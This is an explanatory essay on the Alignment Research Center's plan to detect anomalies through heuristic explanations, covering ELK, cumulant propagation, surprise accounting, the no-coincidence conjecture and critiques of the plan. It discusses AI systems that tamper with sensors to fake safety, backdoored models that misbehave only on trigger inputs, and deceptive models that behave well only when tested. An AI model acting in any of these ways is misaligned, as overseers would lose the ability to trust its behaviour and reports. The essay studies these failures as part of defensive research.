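Christiano illustrates the plan with the Game of Life. Some scientists can't see the grid and don't know its rules, but they have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, that report whether a cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this 0.01% of the time, 100 times as often. They suspect that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing that a glider is a pattern of five live cells.

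The scientists train a model that reproduces the sensor readings. Suppose the model contains a large grid on which each cell has a 10% chance of starting alive, and the model runs the rules for 1,000 steps. The most naive explanation treats all cells as independent. This implies that A and B are unrelated, so the explanation can't account for the pattern.

A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider occasionally appear by chance on the diagonal through A and B. Usually nothing is in the way, so the rules carry the glider through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This explanation gives an estimated rate of about 0.004%, which is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected from coincidence.

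The scientists can use this explanation to examine a new case by checking whether a glider appeared in the model's grid and whether its path was clear. In this example, they could read the explanation and learn what a glider looks like. But people may be unable to understand an explanation of a network with trillions of parameters, so ARC wants an automatic check.

The ε test deals with rarer causes. In Christiano's example, gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors. The remaining 0.01% comes from acorns, small patterns that grow into something much larger and might occasionally set off both sensors with the right timing. If the scientists only require an explanation to cover 99.9% of the correlation, it can leave out acorns, so the test flags any case that an acorn caused.

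The glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, corresponds to a new but honest way of protecting the diamond. Its gliders are real, but the basic test flags them because, in the normal explanation, gliders form by chance at the start. The repair with two sensors should accept them, because a glider is still the most recent cause that A and B share.

| What happens | Basic test | Hoped-for result with the repair |
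|---|---|---|
| A glider forms by chance and travels from A to B | Accepted | Accepted |
| One glider passes A and a different one passes B | Flagged | Flagged |
| A glider passes A and crashes, and a new one forms nearby and reaches B | Flagged | Flagged |
| A glider gun sends a glider from A to B | Flagged | Accepted |
| A machine clears the path so that a glider can get from A to B | Flagged | Accepted, depending on how the scientists specify the glider |

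Christiano said that ARC was not sure of the result in the last column. If the repair fails, the scientists have an anomaly detector rather than a glider detector, which might be useful but would not solve ELK. The example is also unusually favourable, because the model is a tidy simulation and Christiano could supply the explanation from what he already knew about gliders. It makes the plan much clearer, but it is little evidence that anyone could find such an explanation in a trained network.

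### What ARC thought could go wrong

ARC divided the work into three tasks: defining what an explanation is, working out how to use one to judge a new input, and finding explanations for the behaviour of real models. In late 2022, the first two each made up about a third of its research.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published soon after the plan, predicts significant progress on defining and using explanations within six months. ARC had no comparable argument that finding explanations was feasible, which made this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. The November post had been more pessimistic, saying there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible "via this plan or any other".

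The argument for such a broad warning starts with a powerful AI that searches through many plans for one after which people will appear safe. As keeping people safe gets harder, for instance because hostile AI systems become more sophisticated, most of the plans that pass will eventually tamper with the sensors. The developers then need a way to separate these plans from the ones that actually keep people safe. ARC had always assumed that an AI able to predict the consequences of both kinds of plan in detail could also tell them apart.

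If this assumption is false, and no efficient procedure can separate honest forecasts from tampered ones, there is no efficient honest reporter for training to find. Training would then fail even if developers had a correct label for every case, however complicated. Better data and penalties only help to select an honest reporter from those that training can reach. That is why ARC called this a deeper problem than ELK.

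ARC's standard for a solution requires a model to report only what it knows. If nothing in the predictor's computation can be used to efficiently distinguish a safe diamond from a faked one, then in a deep sense the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. Failing to report it might not even count as a counterexample to ELK as ARC had posed it, but the search would still select plans that tamper with the sensors.

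This argument is about telling cases apart, but ARC's plan needs explanations. A network might learn from labelled examples to recognise tampering even if nobody could find an explanation of the predictor's forecasts. ARC's plan would then fail, but other approaches to ELK could still succeed. ARC had two reasons to think that telling cases apart and finding explanations were either both possible or both impossible. First, in the examples where its methods for finding explanations failed, training also seemed unable to produce an honest reporter, even with correct labels. Second, Christiano expected that an argument for why cases can be told apart would, more likely than not, also suggest that explanations can be found. At the end of 2022, ARC had no strong argument that the two tasks are always possible and no convincing counterexample to either.

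ARC considered the objection that its approach merely moved the whole difficulty of alignment into finding explanations. It replied that a formal definition would make finding an explanation a well-defined search problem in which a computer can check each candidate. That would be progress, since much of the traditional difficulty in alignment lies in specifying what one wants, but the search could still take too long to be feasible.

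Ramana Kumar, who had won a prize in ARC's contest, objected that nobody could refute the plan. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone even though the normal explanation still applies, and he thought the plan in effect defined knowledge so that this couldn't happen. Christiano answered that one could look for a counterexample without using the word "know", by looking for a model that pursues a complex plan to tamper with the sensors while no explanation distinguishes this from the normal case. He added that once ARC had working methods, experiments could test them.

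ARC proposed several experiments on anomaly detection because existing models posed hard cases of it but not of ELK. In one, an attacker trains a model to behave normally except on certain trigger inputs, and a defender who has committed to a method in advance must recognise those inputs when they arrive. In another, researchers try to distinguish different reasons for the same output. For example, a character in a story might give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the model thinks the character doesn't. Later tests gave mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks. They thought such methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not yet for high-stakes ones.

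Even if finding explanations proved impossible in the worst case, ARC hoped to give researchers who study the insides of networks a precise goal, a way to measure progress towards it, and concrete examples of where the task becomes intractable. It did not expect most of the benefit of its work to come from a complete solution.

In July 2023, Xu told Filan more bluntly that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". But he expected the plan to deal with both deceptive alignment and ELK if the basic picture was right. The plan's failure would be strong evidence against Christiano's 50% estimate for a worst-case solution only if it failed because honest and tampered forecasts can't be distinguished at all.

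## What is a heuristic explanation, and how much of the theory exists?

ARC's plan for detecting anomalies requires an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond, but in 2022 ARC could not define such an explanation. A proof would qualify, but ARC doubts that anyone could prove much about a large neural network. ARC looked instead at how mathematicians make good guesses about things they can't prove.

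### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple default. If someone knows roughly how likely A and B are, but nothing about how they are related, the best guess is that they are unrelated:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

The guess is open to revision, and changes as soon as somebody points out a connection.

Mathematicians use this rule to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower the estimate, but the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

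The rule can also be badly wrong. For x and x + 1, it predicts with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability accounts for chance, but not for a connection between the numbers that nobody has noticed yet.

A smaller example shows the whole process. Let x, y and z be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. How often is (x AND y) OR (x AND z) true? Each clause is true 1/4 of the time. If the clauses were independent, both would be true 1/16 of the time, and the answer would be

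1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16.

But the clauses share x, so both are true whenever all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. The revised answer is

1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8.

This is exactly right, because there are no other connections to find.

### How this differs from proof and from sampling

One could also prove the answer by listing all eight combinations of bits and counting the three that make the formula true, or estimate it by drawing 1,000 random combinations, which would typically give an answer within about 0.015 of 3/8. Any of these methods works for a formula with three bits.

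A proof about a large network has to allow for every way its parts might interact. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of a neuron that detects curves and passes its result to a later neuron. Proving anything about the later neuron would require ruling out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. A heuristic explanation assumes no such detector exists until someone finds one. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small network that picks the largest of several numbers. ARC then produced a heuristic explanation of the same network, which gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

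Sampling works on any network but is very inefficient for rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an output appears only if three unrelated conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The output's probability is about 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions could measure each separately, with about three million samples in total.

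Sampling also doesn't reveal why a network behaves as it does. If someone scrambled a circuit without changing its outputs, samples would give the same estimate. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish deductive estimates, which work forward from the structure of a computation, from inductive ones, which generalise from observed outputs. For example, suppose a sum has a huge number of terms, each expected to be 0, and someone computes 1,000 random terms and finds that every one is 7. A deductive estimate of the sum rises by 7,000, the total of those terms, while an inductive estimate rises far more because the remaining terms are probably 7 as well.

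The inductive estimate is clearly more likely to be accurate here, but it doesn't explain the sevens. ARC wants deductive estimates because it wants that explanation. Christiano and colleagues could not formally define the distinction between inductive and deductive estimates. Banning randomness wouldn't rule out inductive estimates, for instance, because one could sample at a fixed list of inputs that only looks random.

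### Following a distribution through a network

To estimate what a network does on average, ARC tracks a summary of the whole range of possible inputs as it passes through the computation.

The simplest method, mean propagation, keeps only the estimated average of each intermediate value. For a sum it adds the averages, which is always correct. For a product it multiplies them, which is correct only if the two values are uncorrelated. On the three-bit formula this gives 7/16. The method can be much less accurate in other cases. If z follows a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1, the average of z × z is 1, but mean propagation gives 0 × 0 = 0.

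Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of values varies together. It uses two rules for products:

average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + Cov(a, b)

Cov(ab, c) = Cov(a, c) × (average of b) + (average of a) × Cov(b, c).

The second rule is an approximation. It is exact when the values are jointly normal, and happens to be exact for the three bits too. A fair bit has a variance of 1/4, so the covariance of xy with x is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The covariance of xy with xz is then 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. Both clauses are therefore true 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8 of the time, which gives the correct answer of 3/8.

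Some relationships don't show up in any pair. Let w be 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. Any two of x, y and w are independent, but all three can never be 1 together. Cumulants measure relationships of this kind. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the covariance, while the third is what remains of a three-way relationship after subtracting everything that averages and covariances account for:

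κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X],

where E stands for the average. For x, y and w it is 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K and presumes that all higher ones are 0. This extends the presumption of independence to larger groups.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. It works as follows:

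1. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, so every average is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. For example, a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights.
3. The fixed function requires an approximation. A common choice, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so a normally distributed value with average 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of about 0.4σ afterwards. Wu and colleagues approximate the function with polynomials and work out the new cumulants from those.
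4. After the last layer, the first cumulant is the estimated average output.

This method does not require running the network on any input. Wu and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently wide networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, a version of it needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial functions when high accuracy is required. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method does not yet work for trained networks, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important.

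### What a good estimator should do

Cumulant propagation is one procedure for one kind of problem. ARC wanted a general theory, in which a program called a heuristic estimator takes any formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess G(Y | Π). It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that it always gives an answer and revises it when it receives more arguments. Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties in 2022:

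- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant c is c.
- **Linearity.** G(aX + bY | Π) = a G(X | Π) + b G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs.** Given a proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Order and repetition.** Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing.
- **Irrelevance.** Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
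- **Presumption of independence.** If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π).

The last two are informal, since nobody has defined an irrelevant argument or a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs, but this is a serious defect. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X with Y is 0.9, as is that of Y with Z, and to save computation nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. If the method presumes that it is 0, the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

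1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible for a square. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. One can repair covariances in this way at a moderate cost, but for higher cumulants Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

They did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. This property may seem essential, but no estimator can guarantee it. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse.

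Someone who chooses arguments selectively can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator. Letting two opponents take turns does not always help. Suppose a third of the terms in an infinite series are positive and the rest are negative, but each positive term is about twice as large as its negative neighbours, so the series has a finite sum. If one side reveals only positive terms and the other only negative ones, in turn, the estimate can rise without limit. Christiano and colleagues found such failures only for badly behaved quantities, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to rely on an automatic search for explanations, which could introduce the same bias. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* lists this as an unsolved part of the programme.

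### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement, that a reasonable estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could, it should already have corrected them.

They illustrate this with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digit is calculated, each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true value, 78.

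Before seeing the second proof, the estimator shouldn't expect its estimate to go either up or down. The iterated estimation property states this for every quantity Y and every smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A related property, called error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate based on the same arguments helps to predict the error:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, for all Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π.

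Both properties are modelled on theorems about ordinary expected values, but for heuristic estimators they are only proposals. A program could cheat on iterated estimation by detecting when it is asked to estimate one of its own later estimates and returning its current estimate. It is still unclear whether also requiring linearity and respect for proofs would rule this out. The properties are also awkward to use in a search for an estimator, because they describe how it handles its own code, which nobody has written yet.

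The same paper therefore tried a test that doesn't involve self-reference. Over a known distribution of problems, an estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its errors are uncorrelated with X:

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but it isn't accurate with respect to c₁, because the term it omits, 2c₁, can be calculated exactly from c₁.

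Christiano and colleagues proved discouraging results about one formal version of unpredictable errors. For products of jointly normal variables, finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle in a large class. In a second problem, an accurate estimator sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that are obviously positive, while a more natural estimator avoided this but was not accurate. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed, and left open whether any other formal version would match their intuitions.

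### Measuring how much an explanation explains

A search for explanations also needs a way to score them. ARC proposed surprise accounting in 2024, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

A lower total is better. The first term prevents an explanation from succeeding merely because it assumes a great deal.

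ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If each output were an independent coin flip, this would amount to 256 bits of surprise.

| What someone notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true 3/4 of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
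| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half. The final gate therefore takes the OR of a statement and its opposite, which is always true. The pattern of NOT gates barely improves the score by itself, but the full explanation depends on it, so a search that only accepted large immediate improvements could miss it.

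This gives a useful standard for when an explanation is good enough. If a network has simply memorised some facts, a table of those facts is an acceptable explanation unless another explanation has a lower total. But the totals depend on choices that the theory doesn't specify. The OR gate adds one bit to the total because ARC assumed that it could only have been AND or OR. With four equally likely types of gate, it would have added two. ARC proved no theorem about surprise accounting, and its later overview still describes the method as an informal framework with many missing details.

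### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

Even a perfect scoring rule would be little help if some behaviour had no explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is optimistic because of a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

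The gates of a reversible circuit never send two different inputs to the same output, so the circuit can run backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

For a circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly, this would be an astonishing coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is roughly

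(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

If n = 20, about a million such outputs should appear, and the chance that none does is about one in 10^455,000. The design that ARC suggests for random circuits allows fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits of this size, so one wouldn't expect any of them to have the property by luck. Yet some reversible circuits do have it. The simplest has it for an obvious reason, since it flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones.

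The conjecture is that there is a single verification program V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of its input. V must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such advice.

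The advice serves as an explanation, but V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37% chance of having property P, so V can reasonably accept it based on that visible structure.

The 99% threshold matters because, if the second condition covered every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most experts and ARC think this is false. With 99%, V only has to detect when a circuit is atypical in a way that might produce the property.

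In the discussion beneath *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary, such as the fact that some program stops after exactly 100 steps. ARC replied that some coincidences are to be expected. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 cases, so an event with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of them by chance. The conjecture, however, concerns only a property that should never occur by chance in any circuit.

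That is a good answer to the objection, but there is little positive evidence for the conjecture. ARC formulated it in 2023 after proving a similar statement about counting triangles in networks of points, but that statement turned out to be too simple to be informative. ARC also generated small circuits with property P, and in each case the reason they had the property was obvious. Small circuits may be a poor guide to larger ones because they have little room for complicated structure.

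*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. This makes the conjecture more important but no more likely to be true. As of late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a proof or refutation. ARC thinks that even if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

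### From better estimates to ELK

An estimate can be accurate without providing what ELK needs. Listing all eight cases of the three-bit formula gives 3/8, just as noticing the shared x does, but the list gives no reason that one could check for in a new case. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that using heuristic arguments for ELK would require a deductive estimator. Nobody has defined that term, so a theorem about accuracy can't establish that an estimator is suitable. The strongest theorem so far also covers untrained networks, while ELK concerns predictors that have learned about the world.

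The theory has not produced a strategy for ELK, but it has made ARC's hopes easier to test. If someone refuted the no-coincidence conjecture, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable and change direction. A breaker could then look for a predictor whose safe-looking forecasts have no short explanation. Such a predictor would threaten ARC's approach in the worst case, though not every approach to ELK. If the conjecture is true, every circuit with the property has suitable advice, but that advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way, and finding it could take an infeasible amount of computation.

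## Can explanations of a trained model be found at all?

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, developers can use it for ELK only if they can find it without using much more compute than training the model took. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Christiano called this step the main technical risk. He had no general argument that it was possible, but he did have a conjecture about how much compute the search would take.

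### Building the explanation during training

Given a formal definition of explanation, searching for explanations would resemble training a model, and the search would be computationally feasible if explanations were no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Christiano hoped that an explanation of a simple fact about it, such as the correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", would need no more parameters than that.

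Suppose developers train a model by trying random changes and keeping the ones that lower the loss. A useful change that takes 20 bits to specify turns up about once in a million tries. If the matching change to the explanation also takes 20 bits, finding it takes another million tries, which only doubles the work. If it takes 40 bits, finding it takes about a trillion tries. So at every step of training, the explanation must not need a bigger change than the model does. Gradient descent is harder to analyse than random tries, but Christiano thought that an argument for random tries could very plausibly extend to it.

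Explanations are not always smaller than models, though. The rules of the Game of Life fit in perhaps 200 bits, while some regularity on the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano, using gliders as his example, answers that a pattern can produce a strong regularity in a randomly filled grid only if it often appears there by chance. A search of random patches of cells will then find the pattern with about as much computation as the model uses to simulate the grid.

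He therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. He said only that this looked plausible and that ARC had no clear counterexample. The conjecture could fail in cases like ARC's eight-input circuit, where a search that looks for immediate improvements could miss the full explanation.

Christiano still thinks this is the riskier part of ARC's work. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand, so people who find far more complex patterns by gradient descent may be able to explain them by gradient descent too. He puts the chance below 50%. I would be wary even of the analogy's modest support, since

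 a pattern has to be fairly simple for a mathematician to notice it at all, and gradient descent has no such limit.

### Must an explanation be mathematical?

ARC's search needs a formal notion of explanation, while interpretability researchers mostly describe what they find in ordinary language. Christiano did not see a large gap between the two. In his caricature, researchers find a neuron for "there is a person in front of the camera", then check that it fires when a person should be there and that a face then appears in the forecast. Finding the neuron is the hard part, and anyone who has found it can also tell a real person from a picture of one. Real networks will represent people in messier ways, but he expected this to make both tasks harder to about the same degree. If ARC's search proved intractable, interpretability in general would face the same obstacle.

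In October 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, with a diagram in which every route to ELK starts from heuristic explanations. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, was not convinced that this formal notion deserved so much weight. In a comment beneath the post, he compared the approach to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to build a theory of all physics on cellular automata, which are grids like the Game of Life. He argued that cellular automata are interesting, and that a better theory of them might even help physicists, but that neither point makes them the foundation of physics.

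Likewise, a better theory of when to treat things as independent might be useful without explaining how a network works. Surprise accounting can compare existing explanations, but it doesn't produce them. Vaintrob also asked for concrete cases, such as which parts of an image network to treat as independent when it generates the random texture of a cat's fur, but ARC had no proposal.

Jacob Hilton of ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and said that his answer did not fully rebut its central concern. He separated four commitments and defended them to different degrees:

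| What ARC might insist on | Hilton's view in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Explanations are mathematical, not stories in words | Comfortable defending it |
| Something like surprise accounting determines what counts as a valid explanation | Quite promising |
| Explanations rest loosely on assumptions of independence | A reasonable best guess |
| Estimators satisfy a specific list of formal properties | Probably too specific, and ARC had focused on it too much |

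So even if Vaintrob is right about independence, the plan could still work, because ARC could change the form of its explanations. The plan needs only the first commitment, and Hilton gave two good reasons for it. First, a capable AI will have concepts for which people have no words, so explanations in words must eventually be incomplete. Second, a trained network is very complicated, but unlike a brain, it was built by a simple mathematical procedure in small automatic steps, so a similar procedure might build its explanation.

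Hilton also argued that interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was the wrong standard, because it would have given Darwin's theory no value until somebody used it to breed better crops. He wanted ARC to start with simple systems it could understand and build from there, as physicists had done, instead of trying to assume nothing about the network. Hilton replied that their views were close, and that ARC was already working on small networks for this purpose.

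Vaintrob had identified a lack of evidence, which is a reason for low confidence but not an obstacle in itself. Hilton pointed out that rival theories of neural networks are in a similar position. But the lack of evidence is a bigger problem for ARC, because its applications all depend on the same unfinished theory, whereas an interpretability researcher who understands only a tenth of a network has still learned something.

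In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob withdrew part of his earlier criticism. He had believed ARC was forcing together two separate subjects, proof and statistics, but changed his mind after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and thinking more about the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might always output 0 because it checks for counterexamples to a true theorem, or because its parts each depend on only a few inputs and by chance they came out that way. A full account of why circuits have surprising properties would need proofs for the first kind of case and statistics for the second.

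He still expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key.

Hidden reasons are a problem for anyone who studies only the finished network, including interpretability researchers. Under the strong form of scrambling that came up in ARC's contest, they could learn nothing from the weights that they couldn't learn from the network's inputs and outputs. An ARC researcher's 2026 overview therefore proposes recording each new structure as training adds it to the weights. This is a second reason to run the search during training, besides the amount of computation it takes.

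### Facts that need no explanation

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a different set of problems in 2025. He had worked on the theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he became very sceptical of it. ARC still recommended his posts to its readers.

Matolcsi doubted that every mathematical coincidence has a fairly simple explanation. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that any square grid whose side length is divisible by 4 can be filled with 1s and −1s so that every two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it.

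The presumption of independence in fact points the other way. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to fill a 20-by-20 grid, two random rows are perpendicular about 17.6% of the time, and there are 190 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable grids would be

2⁴⁰⁰ × 0.176¹⁹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²³,

yet such grids exist. Mathematicians can construct one of this size, but a construction for one size is not a reason that covers them all. A single awkward conjecture doesn't refute ARC's principle, since somebody may yet find the reason. If some behaviour of a network really had no explanation, though, ARC's plan would fail for that network however good the search was.

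Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network learns from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full explanation involves an election and the history that led to it, none of which is in the network. So an explanation of the network treats the pairing as a brute fact about the training data, which ARC calls an empirical regularity. But if "the model behaves well whenever people test it" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation won't show whether the model is deceiving them. ARC had listed empirical regularities as an open subproblem in 2024. In Matolcsi's experience, ARC often put off its hardest questions until it could solve this one.

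ARC wanted a scoring rule to separate the two kinds of fact, rather than drawing the line by hand. The rule would make the search explain the important things first, within a budget set as a share of the model's training computation. To expose a deceptive model, the search would have to easily break "behaves well in tests" into smaller claims, such as "wants power" and "expects good behaviour in tests to help it get power", without also trying to break down "Obama".

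Matolcsi's example of what could go wrong is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that merely listed them. A scoring rule that rewarded this would direct the search toward rediscovering Newton's physics. Such discoveries could take any amount of computation, and the search might use up its budget before it reached anything dangerous.

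Matolcsi wasn't sure that the obvious fix, explaining only what the model knows, makes sense. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it is hard to say what such a network "understands". The fix also relies on the notion of what a model knows, which ARC has never formally defined.

ARC considered working backwards from disasters instead. Suppose developers have a trusted weaker model that can recognise any catastrophic action by a stronger model if it thinks for long enough. It is too slow to check every action, but developers could treat the two models as one system and explain why that system so rarely reports a catastrophe. Ideally, this would focus the search on the parts of the stronger model that matter. ARC had no method for doing this, and the trusted model might not stay trustworthy over a very long chain of reasoning.

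Some explanations also have to refer to goals. Most customers expect to find food in a shop only because they know that its staff are competent and have the job of stocking the shelves. But this kind of explanation can't distinguish guarding the diamond from tampering with the cameras, a problem much like the one Filan raised with Xu in 2023. Matolcsi knew of no rule for how much of an explanation may rely on goals.

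Anyone who studies neural networks has to decide which facts to leave unexplained. A human researcher can stop when an account seems detailed enough, but ARC needs a formula that gives the right stopping point every time, including for models that no person understands. Matolcsi's objections therefore apply to interpretability in general but are much more serious for ARC. They show that ARC's plan lacked a necessary step in early 2025, but they don't show that the step is impossible.

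He gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working and said his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He explained that, given the stakes, any higher number would oblige him to work at ARC, so his 0% is not a careful estimate of a small probability.

### The replies to Matolcsi

One defender of the plan answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Without anyone specifying it, gradient descent leads a language model to memorise "Obama" but derive facts about falling fruit from something more general, because this lowers the loss. The defender argued that if the score for explanations paralleled the training loss, the search would treat as brute facts only what the model treats as brute facts. Deception would not be among them, because a deceptive model works out when to deceive.

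Matolcsi replied that gradient descent has an easier task because it can use its capacity for whatever improves performance. The search for explanations would have to account for scheming even when doing so neither affected performance nor simplified the explanation, while ignoring everything else that made no difference. He did not see what kind of score could make the search do this.

An ARC researcher, speaking personally, argued that even if the larger plan failed, a formal framework that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, just as a complete understanding of a network's internal parts would be. Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting, but asked what anyone could do with it without first dealing with empirical regularities.

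The researcher conceded that he was basically right, since any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception ARC could think of was low probability estimation (LPE), which means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in random samples. In that case, developers could define both the inputs and the catastrophe by formula, for instance by having another network generate the inputs from random numbers. But that network would also have learned from real data, so ARC would have to explain it too. The researcher still preferred to develop the framework first, because the problem of brute facts would be more concrete afterwards. This order is sensible, but it leaves the smaller goal without a compelling safety application of its own.

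In 2026 somebody who had just returned to ARC wrote a longer reply. This was evidently Christiano, who came back that year as executive director. He wrote that ARC had changed its position on brute facts, which are facts that have no explanation. It used to think that even some facts about formal systems might be brute facts. One example was that a queen in chess is worth about nine pawns. This was alarming because a model's honesty might then have no explanation either. ARC now expects to explain everything about a computation, and accepts brute facts only about the data that come from outside it. An estimator should be able to work out how much losing the queen lowers a given player's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out a sample of games.

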